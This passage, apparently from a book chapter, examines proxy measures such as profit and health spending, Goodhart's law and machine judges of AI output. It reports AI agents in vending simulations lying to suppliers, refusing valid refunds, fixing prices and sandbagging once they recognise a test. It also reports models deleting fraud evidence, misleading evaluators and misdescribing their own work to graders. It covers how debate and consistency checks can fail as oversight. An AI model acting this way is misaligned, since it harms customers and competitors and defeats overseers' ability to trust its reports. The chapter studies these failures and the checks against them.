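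The regulator restricted Waymo's service without waiting for a crash. It had repeated evidence that the cars were entering closed lanes, a violation that can be established without statistics. The decision seems right, even though the service is probably much safer than human drivers on average. That average is a good reason to let the cars operate in cities, but it is weak evidence that a construction worker on Highway 101 is safe around them.

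### When there is no outcome to wait for

Some decisions can't be judged by what happens afterwards. A parole board that releases a prisoner will learn from the prisoner's later conduct whether it was right about the risk of another crime, but not whether the punishment for the first crime was long enough.

A social media company that removes a post as a threat can sometimes learn later whether the author meant it. When it removes a cruel joke about a dead politician, it is applying a standard of what people should have to put up with, and no later event will show whether the joke was acceptable. Follow-up data may still be relevant, for example if it shows that posts of a certain kind regularly lead to harassment, but the company still has to decide how much censorship that harassment justifies.

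Many decisions combine a forecast with a value judgment. Deciding whether to demand bail involves predicting whether the defendant will come back to court, but it also involves judging how bad it is to demand bail unnecessarily, which can't be learned from any number of additional Dane County cases.

Deployers can test such decisions for consistency, for example by checking whether a moderation system treats a joke about a politician the same way when the politician's party is changed. A system can pass that test and still be too strict with both parties. Deployers can also count how many users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. But a successful appeal shows only that another person disagreed with the decision, and users who expect to lose may never appeal.

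## When the measure of success is only a proxy, such as profit

When no later outcome will show whether a system's decisions were right, deployers usually judge the system by a number they already collect, such as a hospital's bills, a moderation team's successful appeals or a business's profits. These numbers are proxies, and most of them look reasonable at first. But deployers often train and test a system on the same proxy. The system can then pass every evaluation and still make bad decisions, because the test has the same flaw as the training.

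### Health spending in place of illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. This help is expensive, so they want to offer it to the people who need it most. Nobody can measure need directly. But every treatment produces a bill, and sicker people usually have bigger bills, so the makers of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict each patient's future costs.

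Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the algorithm's scores with medical records at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put patients with scores in the top 3% forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Worse access to care probably explains part of that gap.

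The checks discussed so far would mostly have missed this mistake. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed the kind of calibration test implied by Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision. Waiting a year for the outcome would have confirmed the predictions, since the recorded outcome was also cost. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme but undid only a small part of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness, taken from diagnoses and test results.

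### Choosing the best score

Health spending was misleading about one group. An unbiased proxy can also mislead when it is noisy and someone uses it to choose the best option.

Suppose a company tries out many versions of a claims system. Let *V* be how much better than average a version really is, and *E* the error in the company's measurement, so that the measured score is *M* = *V* + *E*. Assume that *V* and *E* are independent, follow normal distributions and have a mean of zero. The company sees only *M* and wants to know what *V* to expect. For normal variables, the best guess is *M* times the covariance of *V* and *M*, divided by the variance of *M*. The covariance is just var(*V*), because the error has nothing to do with the true value, and the variance of *M* is the sum of the two variances. Therefore

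expected *V* given *M* = *M* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is luck, so a version that scores 20 points above average is really about 10 points better.

The table applies the formula to a company that tests 100 versions and keeps the one with the highest score. The versions' true values have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Variance of the error, relative to the true values | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
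|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| Equal | 35 | 18 |
| 4 times as large | 56 | 11 |
| 9 times as large | 79 | 8 |

A worse proxy makes the highest-scoring system look better, so a manager who compared departments by their highest score would favour the department with the sloppiest measurements.

This problem is not yet dangerous, because the winning version is still better than average, testing more versions still helps a little, and a company that knows roughly how noisy its measure is can discount the score accordingly.

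The reassuring conclusion depends on errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the shape of the error's tail is critical. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal. The strong version is more likely when errors have long tails, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

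Suppose that one in 10,000 possible refund policies exploits a loophole, such as sending complaints to an email address that nobody reads, and that these policies score far above any honest one. A company that tries 100 policies has about a 1% chance of finding one. A company whose software tries a million will find about 100, and they will fill the top of its ranking. Both companies use the same measure, but it works well enough only for the one that tries fewer policies.

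### Other ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise their scheme. The noise in the table above is what they call regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which produces a tall team but not the best one. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to deal with because the discount in the formula corrects for it.

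In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within the ordinary range but stops tracking it outside that range. A benefits office might find that clerks who finish 40 claims a day are more competent than those who finish 20. If it then rewards speed until someone finishes 400, that person has stopped reading the files. Data from the ordinary range give no warning of this change. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and notes that the change is harder to anticipate because it is sharp.

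Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to write answers that another model scores highly, using the score as a proxy for quality. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the scoring model may learn to reward length, and the first model then writes longer answers that are no better.

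Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who knows the measure and manipulates it, such as a borrower who learns which answers on the form improve a credit score. According to the 2022 study, its experiments were unlikely to show this because its models were not powerful enough, and its results might not hold for models that are. Models have improved a great deal since then.

A measure can also leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised this problem, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises their result as showing that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI uses resources optimally. For example, suppose a claims team divides 100 hours of staff time a week between closing claims and checking them, and its manager counts only closed claims. Every hour moved from checking to closing raises the count. A lazy manager might out of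 habit leave 30 hours for checking, but a perfect optimiser would leave none, even though nobody decided that checking was worthless.

### What profit counts

Profit is more defensible than most proxies as a measure of something worthwhile. A firm that makes a product for less than customers willingly pay for it earns a profit and leaves those customers better off. Profit is also convenient for a company that has handed its decisions to software, since the figure is already in the accounts and no reviewer has to judge individual cases.

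But profit includes transfers, which move money from one party to another without producing anything useful. If a vending machine takes a customer's $3 and dispenses nothing, and the operator wrongly refuses a refund, the operator's profit is $3 higher than it should be and the customer is $3 poorer. The wrong refusal counts as a small success in the operator's accounts, just as wrong refusals did in the savings that DWP reported from its advances model.

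The invented figures below compare ways for a vending company to add $3,000 to its profit in a year.

| What the company does | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks drinks that people prefer | +$3,000 | +$2,000 | +$5,000 |
| Refuses 1,000 valid refunds of $3 | +$3,000 | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Agrees with a rival to raise prices, so that some people go thirsty | +$3,000 | −$3,500 | −$500 |

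An owner who sees only the first column of figures can't tell these apart. In the notation above, *M* is profit, *V* is the total benefit and *E* is whatever the company has taken from others, minus whatever it has given them. In the formula, *E* was bad luck that nobody controlled, so it was sensible to discount the score. Here the company controls *E*, and for a system that is good at raising profit, taking from others may be the easiest way to do it. No discount will fix that, because the right discount depends on how the system made the money.

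Profit does reflect some mistreatment of customers, because they can stop buying, write angry reviews or sue, and the losses eventually show up in the accounts. For a local shop with regular customers, this may be enough. It works less well when the victim can't tell what happened or was never coming back. A tourist who loses $3 to a vending machine in a strange city has no repeat business to withdraw, and few people would sue over that amount.

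### Rents set by software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to large American landlords. Until recently, the software used confidential information from competing landlords, including the rents in their actual leases. An option called auto-accept let landlords apply recommendations within preset limits without an employee approving each one. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued RealPage, alleging that it helped landlords align their rents when they should have been competing, and that it encouraged them to accept its recommendations.

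Rent-setting software can raise a landlord's revenue in two ways, and the landlord's accounts would not distinguish between them. It may cut the rent when demand is weak and fill a flat that would have stood empty, which is good for the tenant too. It can also make each landlord less afraid that competitors will charge less. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of both effects in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2023). Rents in buildings that used pricing software were higher in booms and lower in slumps than rents in similar buildings without it. Rents were also higher where more of the competing buildings used the software, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected flats.

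Human review would probably not have helped tenants much here. Auto-accept moved the property manager from in the loop to on the loop, if the manager was monitoring the recommendations at all. But even a manager who carefully examined every recommendation would have done so for the landlord. If the manager's bonus depends on revenue, the manager judges the recommendations by the same proxy the software uses.

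The Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The company's software may not use competitors' current confidential data to recommend a rent, and any confidential data used to train its models must be at least a year old. RealPage must also change features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The software may still be designed to maximize a landlord's revenue, but the settlement prohibits one way of doing so. The law usually deals with profit like this, by restricting how it can be earned. Reaching the settlement required investigators who could see how the software produced its recommendations.

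### A year with a vending machine

Researchers have tested what AI systems do when profit is their only instruction. The most extensive tests use a simulated vending machine business built by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, which are models that act on their own over a long period. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go bankrupt. The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance.

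Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 commercial models in this business, some alone and some in groups of four that shared a market. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that the researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. The agents denied refunds by calling defects normal variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. Some fixed prices with their rivals. Three agents formed a cartel called Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another charging less than the agreed price.

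The agents also paid a fee for the text they generated, so thinking cost them money. In their logs, they weigh refund requests carefully at first and later dismiss most of them, often without looking at them. This result probably applies the most widely, because checking a claim costs money, and anyone judged only on what remains after costs has a reason to check less. For example, an insurance office that scores its staff on net savings gives them a reason to stop reading claim files.

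Andon Labs has continued to test new models in two settings. In the solo test, the agent has the market to itself. In the competitive test, called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished the solo test with an average of $11,182, the highest of any model when it came out in July 2026. It broke 11 truces in the Arena, where it did not win. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about $3,200. The broken truces can't explain the $11,182, because the solo test has no rivals to make a truce with.

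*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch article, describes how one price agreement in the Arena collapsed. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol but declined to report it. When Opus 5 matched that price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management acknowledged such reports but never acted on them.

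TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both results may be accurate, because a model can do well on its developer's tests for deception and still break a promise to a competitor when its bank balance is the only measure of success.

### Whether cheating pays

By September 2026, Andon Labs had tested several newer models. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares their earnings and conduct. It defines a lie fairly strictly because models often misremember prices. A false statement counts only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

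| Model | Average balance, solo test | Conduct reported, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

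The right-hand column can't be predicted from the middle one. The most profitable model was also the most honest, but the model just behind it in profit kept stock it hadn't paid for. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower prices were what its last distributor had charged. Its year-end balance combines any savings made this way with what it earned by selling drinks.

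*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, earned much less than its recent predecessors. It also showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, though it still sometimes fixed prices. Most of its losses were unrelated to this better behaviour, so they are not good evidence that behaving well reduces profit. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, accepted prices roughly twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also did better when set to reason less, which suggests that part of the problem was technical.

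Opus 4.8's good behaviour was also less reassuring than it looked, because the model seemed to turn down unethical deals mainly to avoid punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for the same choices. If avoiding punishment was the motive, Opus 4.8 might not turn down such deals when it expected nobody to check.

Misconduct did not guarantee success either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in the Arena, but it finished behind Opus 4.8 and behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted any collusion. Models could also have earned much more by running the business better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, and GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that.

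These results are good evidence of what some models will do when profit is all that counts, but weaker evidence of what they would do in a business that a regulator might investigate. They come from a game with a single measure of success and a management that ignored complaints. Lying in a game such as poker doesn't make someone a liar, and an agent that knows its customers are simulated harms nobody by keeping their $3. Some models did reason this way. But Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation.

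A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its profits. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November, recognized that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came 12th. A low balance might therefore mean that a model is bad at running a shop, or only that it didn't treat the shop as real.

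In Andon Labs' newest test, which uses real money, three models each started five businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results for individual companies, such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which made 2 sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up, which made 4 sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales.

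A model that had spent nothing would have beaten them all. Over 77 hours, advertising is mostly a cost, because the customers it attracts may only arrive later. Short-run profit therefore makes an idle business look better than one that is still getting established. The problem is the length of the test rather than the use of profit, but managers make the same mistake when they judge a system by its first quarter.

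### Giving a goal instead of an order

None of the agents in these simulations had a human owner who stood to gain. In practice, someone chooses the goal and can use that choice to ask for misconduct indirectly. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies of this, with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine. In one version, those who delegated wrote rules for what the machine should report for each roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write a rule that misreported a roll. In another, they set a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, which determined how the machine reported the rolls.

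About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules, and only 12% to 16% when they used the dial. A rule that reports a two as a six is plainly a lie, but turning the dial towards profit can pass for a business preference, even though the person has a good idea what will happen.

Unlike the hospital's managers, who presumably wanted to help the sickest patients and were misled by spending figures, Köbis's participants got what they wanted, and the vague goal made it easier to want it. Such experiments involve small sums, and a manager at a real firm has to think about their reputation and the legal department. But the manager also has colleagues who chose the same goal, and may never see a customer who was refused.

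Köbis and colleagues also asked people and language models to carry out instructions to cheat. The models complied with fully dishonest instructions far more often than the people did. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Employees who refuse dishonest orders have long been one protection against bad targets, and replacing them with machines removes that protection unless the machines also refuse.

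Some models do refuse, and models differ widely. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to protect its profitability and obey its chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had discovered fraud and was lying injured in the basement after meeting the chief executive. The chief executive then asked the model to delete what the employee had written. Each model faced the scenario ten times. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or the violence. Four models never deleted anything, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

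The scenario can't separate the effect of the profit goal from the effect of a direct order, because every run included both. The models also date from January 2026 or earlier. Even so, with the same goal, one model called for help in all ten runs, while others destroyed evidence every time. An instruction to pursue profit leaves much of a model's behavior to be determined by its training.

Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold managers responsible for what their software does, on the assumption that they will supervise it. He adds that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a person has to be involved in every decision, as Harvard Gazette reports. Managers who are liable but can't practically review individual cases will want a figure that summarises them, and the easiest one to get is likely to be profit again.

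### Christiano's argument

So far, somebody outside the system has always been able to see what the measure missed. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that this may not last. The first half of the essay, "You get what you measure", describes a failure in which no machine malfunctions or rebels.

Some goals are easy to pursue by trial and error because the results come back quickly as a number. It is fairly easy to find out which message persuades a voter, and much harder to find out which one helps the voter work out what is true. Similarly, police can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes they prevented, and a doctor can find out how satisfied patients are more easily than whether their lives are going well. Trial and error improves the easily measured results and may do nothing for the others.

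People already favour goals they can measure, but they are not very good at pursuing them, and they can also reason about what they really want. Machine learning makes trial and error a much more powerful way to pursue measurable goals, but it doesn't automatically improve people's reasoning to the same degree. So the gap between the two methods widens, and organisations that use machine learning this way outcompete those that hold back.

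Christiano expects people to notice the problem at first and correct their measures. If firms raise profits by deceiving customers, regulators will count complaints as well. But the number of complaints is also a proxy, and a capable system can lower it by making customers merely feel well treated or by making it tedious to complain. Each correction adds another measure for systems to target, and eventually the deceptions become too complicated for people to follow. People gradually lose influence without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

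In discussion under the essay, Christiano said he thought people could probably build systems that really avoid killing anyone, and that footage of the results would look fine to a human judge even after things had gone badly wrong. Noticing the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes how failure would happen if it did.

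Parts of this argument are well supported. Search does find loopholes, the vending agents took money from customers and suppliers, and the hospital algorithm optimised the bill. The claim that repair eventually stops working is the weakest step, because nothing observed so far tests it directly.

### Whether institutions can keep repairing their measures

Institutions used bad measures long before computers, and have often replaced them. Wells Fargo, an American bank, used to set staff targets for the number of products sold to each customer. Under pressure to meet them, employees opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million, and the bank abolished the targets. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm on a version that predicted health as well as costs,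 which reduced the measured disparity by 84%.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* recommends that organisations limit the damage by using several measures instead of one, combining them with people's own accounts of what is happening, and involving those whom the decisions affect. A system that raises profit by refusing refunds would look worse if someone also counted the valid claims it had refused. Using several measures makes cheating harder because a strategy has to satisfy all of them at once, but a system can still sacrifice anything that none of them covers.

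In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's argument. People have always had to rely on agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and fund managers, and economists have studied the results for decades. Agents exploit their position and their employers lose by it, but Hanson saw nothing in that work suggesting that these losses become catastrophic as agents become more capable. Most people would rather have a clever lawyer than a stupid one, even though a clever lawyer is better at overcharging them.

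Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same economic literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that it settles little. Its models rarely include an agent much more capable than its employer, and they generally assume that the employer can enforce a contract. Their conclusion seems right, because the client with the clever lawyer is protected by professional rules, and by judges and other lawyers who are about as clever as the lawyer. Hanson's evidence comes from cases where the people who check on agents are about as capable as the agents.

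Another researcher, Carl Shulman, objected to Christiano in the discussion of the essay that AI could repair our measures as well as exploit them. He argued that if people have fairly well-behaved AI, they will immediately use it to build better-behaved AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users into clicking. If they can no longer reverse such harms, they will go on to lose almost all control. He therefore thought that the long period in which society drifts towards the wrong goals is unstable and probably won't last.

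Christiano partly agreed. He accepted that events might move quickly once things had gone wrong, and he thought weaker AI systems could recognise early signs of tampering, so the most blatant failures would come late. He still regarded the earlier period as the one that mattered, however short, because people could still change course then.

Shulman's remedy is promising where people can check the repair. If an AI audits a hospital's records and reports that Black patients are sicker at the same score, a statistician can verify that in a day. If the AI's advice is too complicated for anyone to check, the hospital has to decide whether to trust it, and will want to know how well its past advice scored. That would bring back the original problem, because the score may itself be only a proxy.

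In the repairs that worked, someone had information that the measure did not include, and someone with power over the deployer was willing to act on it. Wells Fargo's customers could find an unfamiliar account on a statement and complain. In the Arena, management never acted on complaints, so the agents learned nothing about what happens when someone responds. The hospital's patients had neither advantage. A patient the algorithm passed over would usually not know that the programme existed, and could hardly have known that a healthier patient had got the place. The correction depended on researchers with access to both the scores and the medical records, and most companies are not required to provide that access.

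## Using machines to judge machines

An audit like the one of the hospital algorithm takes a team of researchers, and a deployer that wants every decision checked can rarely afford such a team. It may instead use a machine judge, an AI model that grades another model's output. For example, an insurer might have one model decide claims and a second read each file and mark the decision right or wrong.

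### Volume, speed and skill

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work, to check a million decisions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that human graders disagree with one another, which makes their results hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. Expert reviewers are even scarcer. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared models with expert judgment on business executives' decisions, acknowledges that adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study after the original experts have moved on.

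Speed matters most when the judge has to stop an action before it does harm. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning. No person could read that much text in time.

Deployers also use machine judges when the work is beyond the available reviewers, or even beyond the people who set the test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day, but the researchers doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average.

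Its score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Errors in an answer key become a bigger problem as machines improve. If the key is wrong for 4% of questions and a model is right 70% of the time, fewer than one in ten of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the share is about two thirds.

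In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale when physicists checked answers marked wrong on six well-known physics tests. On the three tests based on published exercises, 148 of the 152 supposed mistakes came from the questions, the answer keys or the automatic graders, and the other four were the model's. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

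After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That probably overstates the improvement. The physicists dropped 86 of the 202 questions. They also examined only questions that Sol got wrong on every attempt, so they would not have found cases where a faulty answer key marked a wrong answer right.

### Grading against a rubric

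Chandra and colleagues did not use a model as the judge because they thought it would add another source of error. Instead, they rewrote the problems so that each had a numerical answer. Decisions about refunds or job applications can't be reduced to numbers this way, so the judge has to be able to read them.

The simplest kind of machine judge receives the decision, the evidence behind it and a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict or a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common versions. The judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Or it can score one answer at a time. This takes fewer judgments but may miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the deployer replaces the judge.

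*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that in that early work, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. This is a good reason to use a machine judge where human graders are reliable, but not to trust one on the physics problems, where a judge that agreed with the experts would have repeated their mistakes.

The scores can also look more precise than they are. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes a test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed only three distinct groups of grades: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. A manager would therefore have had no reason to prefer a system that scored 8 to one that scored 7.

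*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists more systematic faults, such as verdicts that depend on the wording of the instructions or the order of the two answers being compared. A deployer can detect dependence on order by swapping the answers and asking again. Most evaluations nevertheless treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections.

A better correction is possible if the deployer knows the judge's catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*. The judge approves a share 1 − *f* of the correct decisions and 1 − *c* of the wrong ones. Working backwards from the share it approves gives

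true accuracy = (share approved − (1 − *c*)) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the judge rejects 70% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, and the system it grades is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. The judge approves 760 correct decisions and 60 wrong ones, so its approval rate is 82%. The formula converts this rate into the system's actual accuracy, (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 80%, where 0.95 and 0.30 are the shares of correct and wrong decisions that the judge approves.

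The correction fails if the catch rate changes without anyone noticing. Suppose the deployer installs a new model that is also right 80% of the time but explains its mistakes more persuasively, so the judge now catches only half of them. The judge approves 86% of the new model's decisions, and the old formula gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. The deployer will wrongly conclude that the new model is more accurate.

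### Answers that learn to persuade

Training can accidentally make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, applied this method to questions about long texts and to programming tasks, and had people check the results under a time limit. The trained models were no more accurate, but the evaluators approved their wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

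In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was correct. It then gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training didn't reward good explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval was therefore a poor measure of accuracy for both models, though the one rewarded for correctness wasn't gaining approval for wrong answers.

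Newer models than those in that study can still give persuasive false accounts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a tempting shortcut. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice at first concluded that the grader was faulty. Then peralice looked more closely and found that the model had described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

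Here the machine judge was right, and a person who trusted the explanation nearly overruled it. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Still, it suggests that a judge should see the underlying evidence, and perhaps reach a verdict before seeing the explanation. That helps less if the decision is too complicated for anyone to follow the evidence without an explanation.

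### Debate before a weaker judge

If one model misleads a judge, a second model might be able to correct the mistake. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two copies of a model argue for different answers to the same question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

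The best argument for debate is that it can reduce a big question to a small one. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, and the judge can check any single step but not the whole thing. Two debaters disagree about the final figure, so each states the figure they get halfway through. If those figures differ, the dispute is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. They keep halving the disputed part until, after ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check, and the debater with the wrong total has to defend a wrong step.

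Debate fails if the honest debater can't find the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may present 1,000 plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater can know that the conclusion is false and still have only a one in a thousand chance of pointing to the bad step. Some questions, such as whether a claimant's story sounds true, don't divide into steps.

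Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% when they followed a debate. Model judges went from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues tested more kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both sides had the same information and the debaters were merely more capable, it helped only sometimes.

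The percentages are out of date, because both debaters and judges have improved a great deal. The difference between the two kinds of task is more likely to last. A judge who lacks a fact can learn it from a debater and check the quotation. The Allegheny call workers corrected their tool with facts of this sort. But a judge who lacks skill has to assess an argument they may not understand, and deployers in medicine or physics would most want debate to work in that case.

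### Consistency checks

A deployer can sometimes prove that a machine has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for machines that are better than the people who would normally grade them. The evaluator gives the machine two or more related cases whose correct answers must obey a rule, then lists the cases where the machine's answers break it.

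"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports contradictions in every area it tested. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were effectively identical. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after a felony was added to the defendant's criminal record. A reviewer can tell that at least one of the two bail decisions was wrong without knowing whether the defendant deserved bail.

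Repeating yes/no decisions with an irrelevant detail changed gives a minimum error rate. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 benefit claims through its software twice, changing only the claimant's name the second time, and 60 claims get a different result. Exactly one decision in each of those 60 pairs is wrong, so at least 60 of the 2,000 decisions, or 3%, are wrong. The true rate could be higher, because the software could have made the same wrong decision twice in any or all of the other 940 pairs.

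A machine's contradictions also don't show that a person would do better. A chess engine that sometimes contradicts itself can still beat every human player, and few judges would rule consistently if they saw the same defendant twice and couldn't remember the first time. A deployer can use a check for contradictions to find faults to repair, or to compare two machines on the same rule, but not to decide whether to replace a machine with a person.

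Somebody also has to choose the rules. The rule about names is easy to defend. The rule that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant is mostly right, but an old conviction could come with evidence that the defendant attended every hearing, which would count in the defendant's favor. If developers train the machine on the same checks, it may learn to repeat its mistakes more consistently, which is a risk with any proxy that becomes a target.

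### Formal proof

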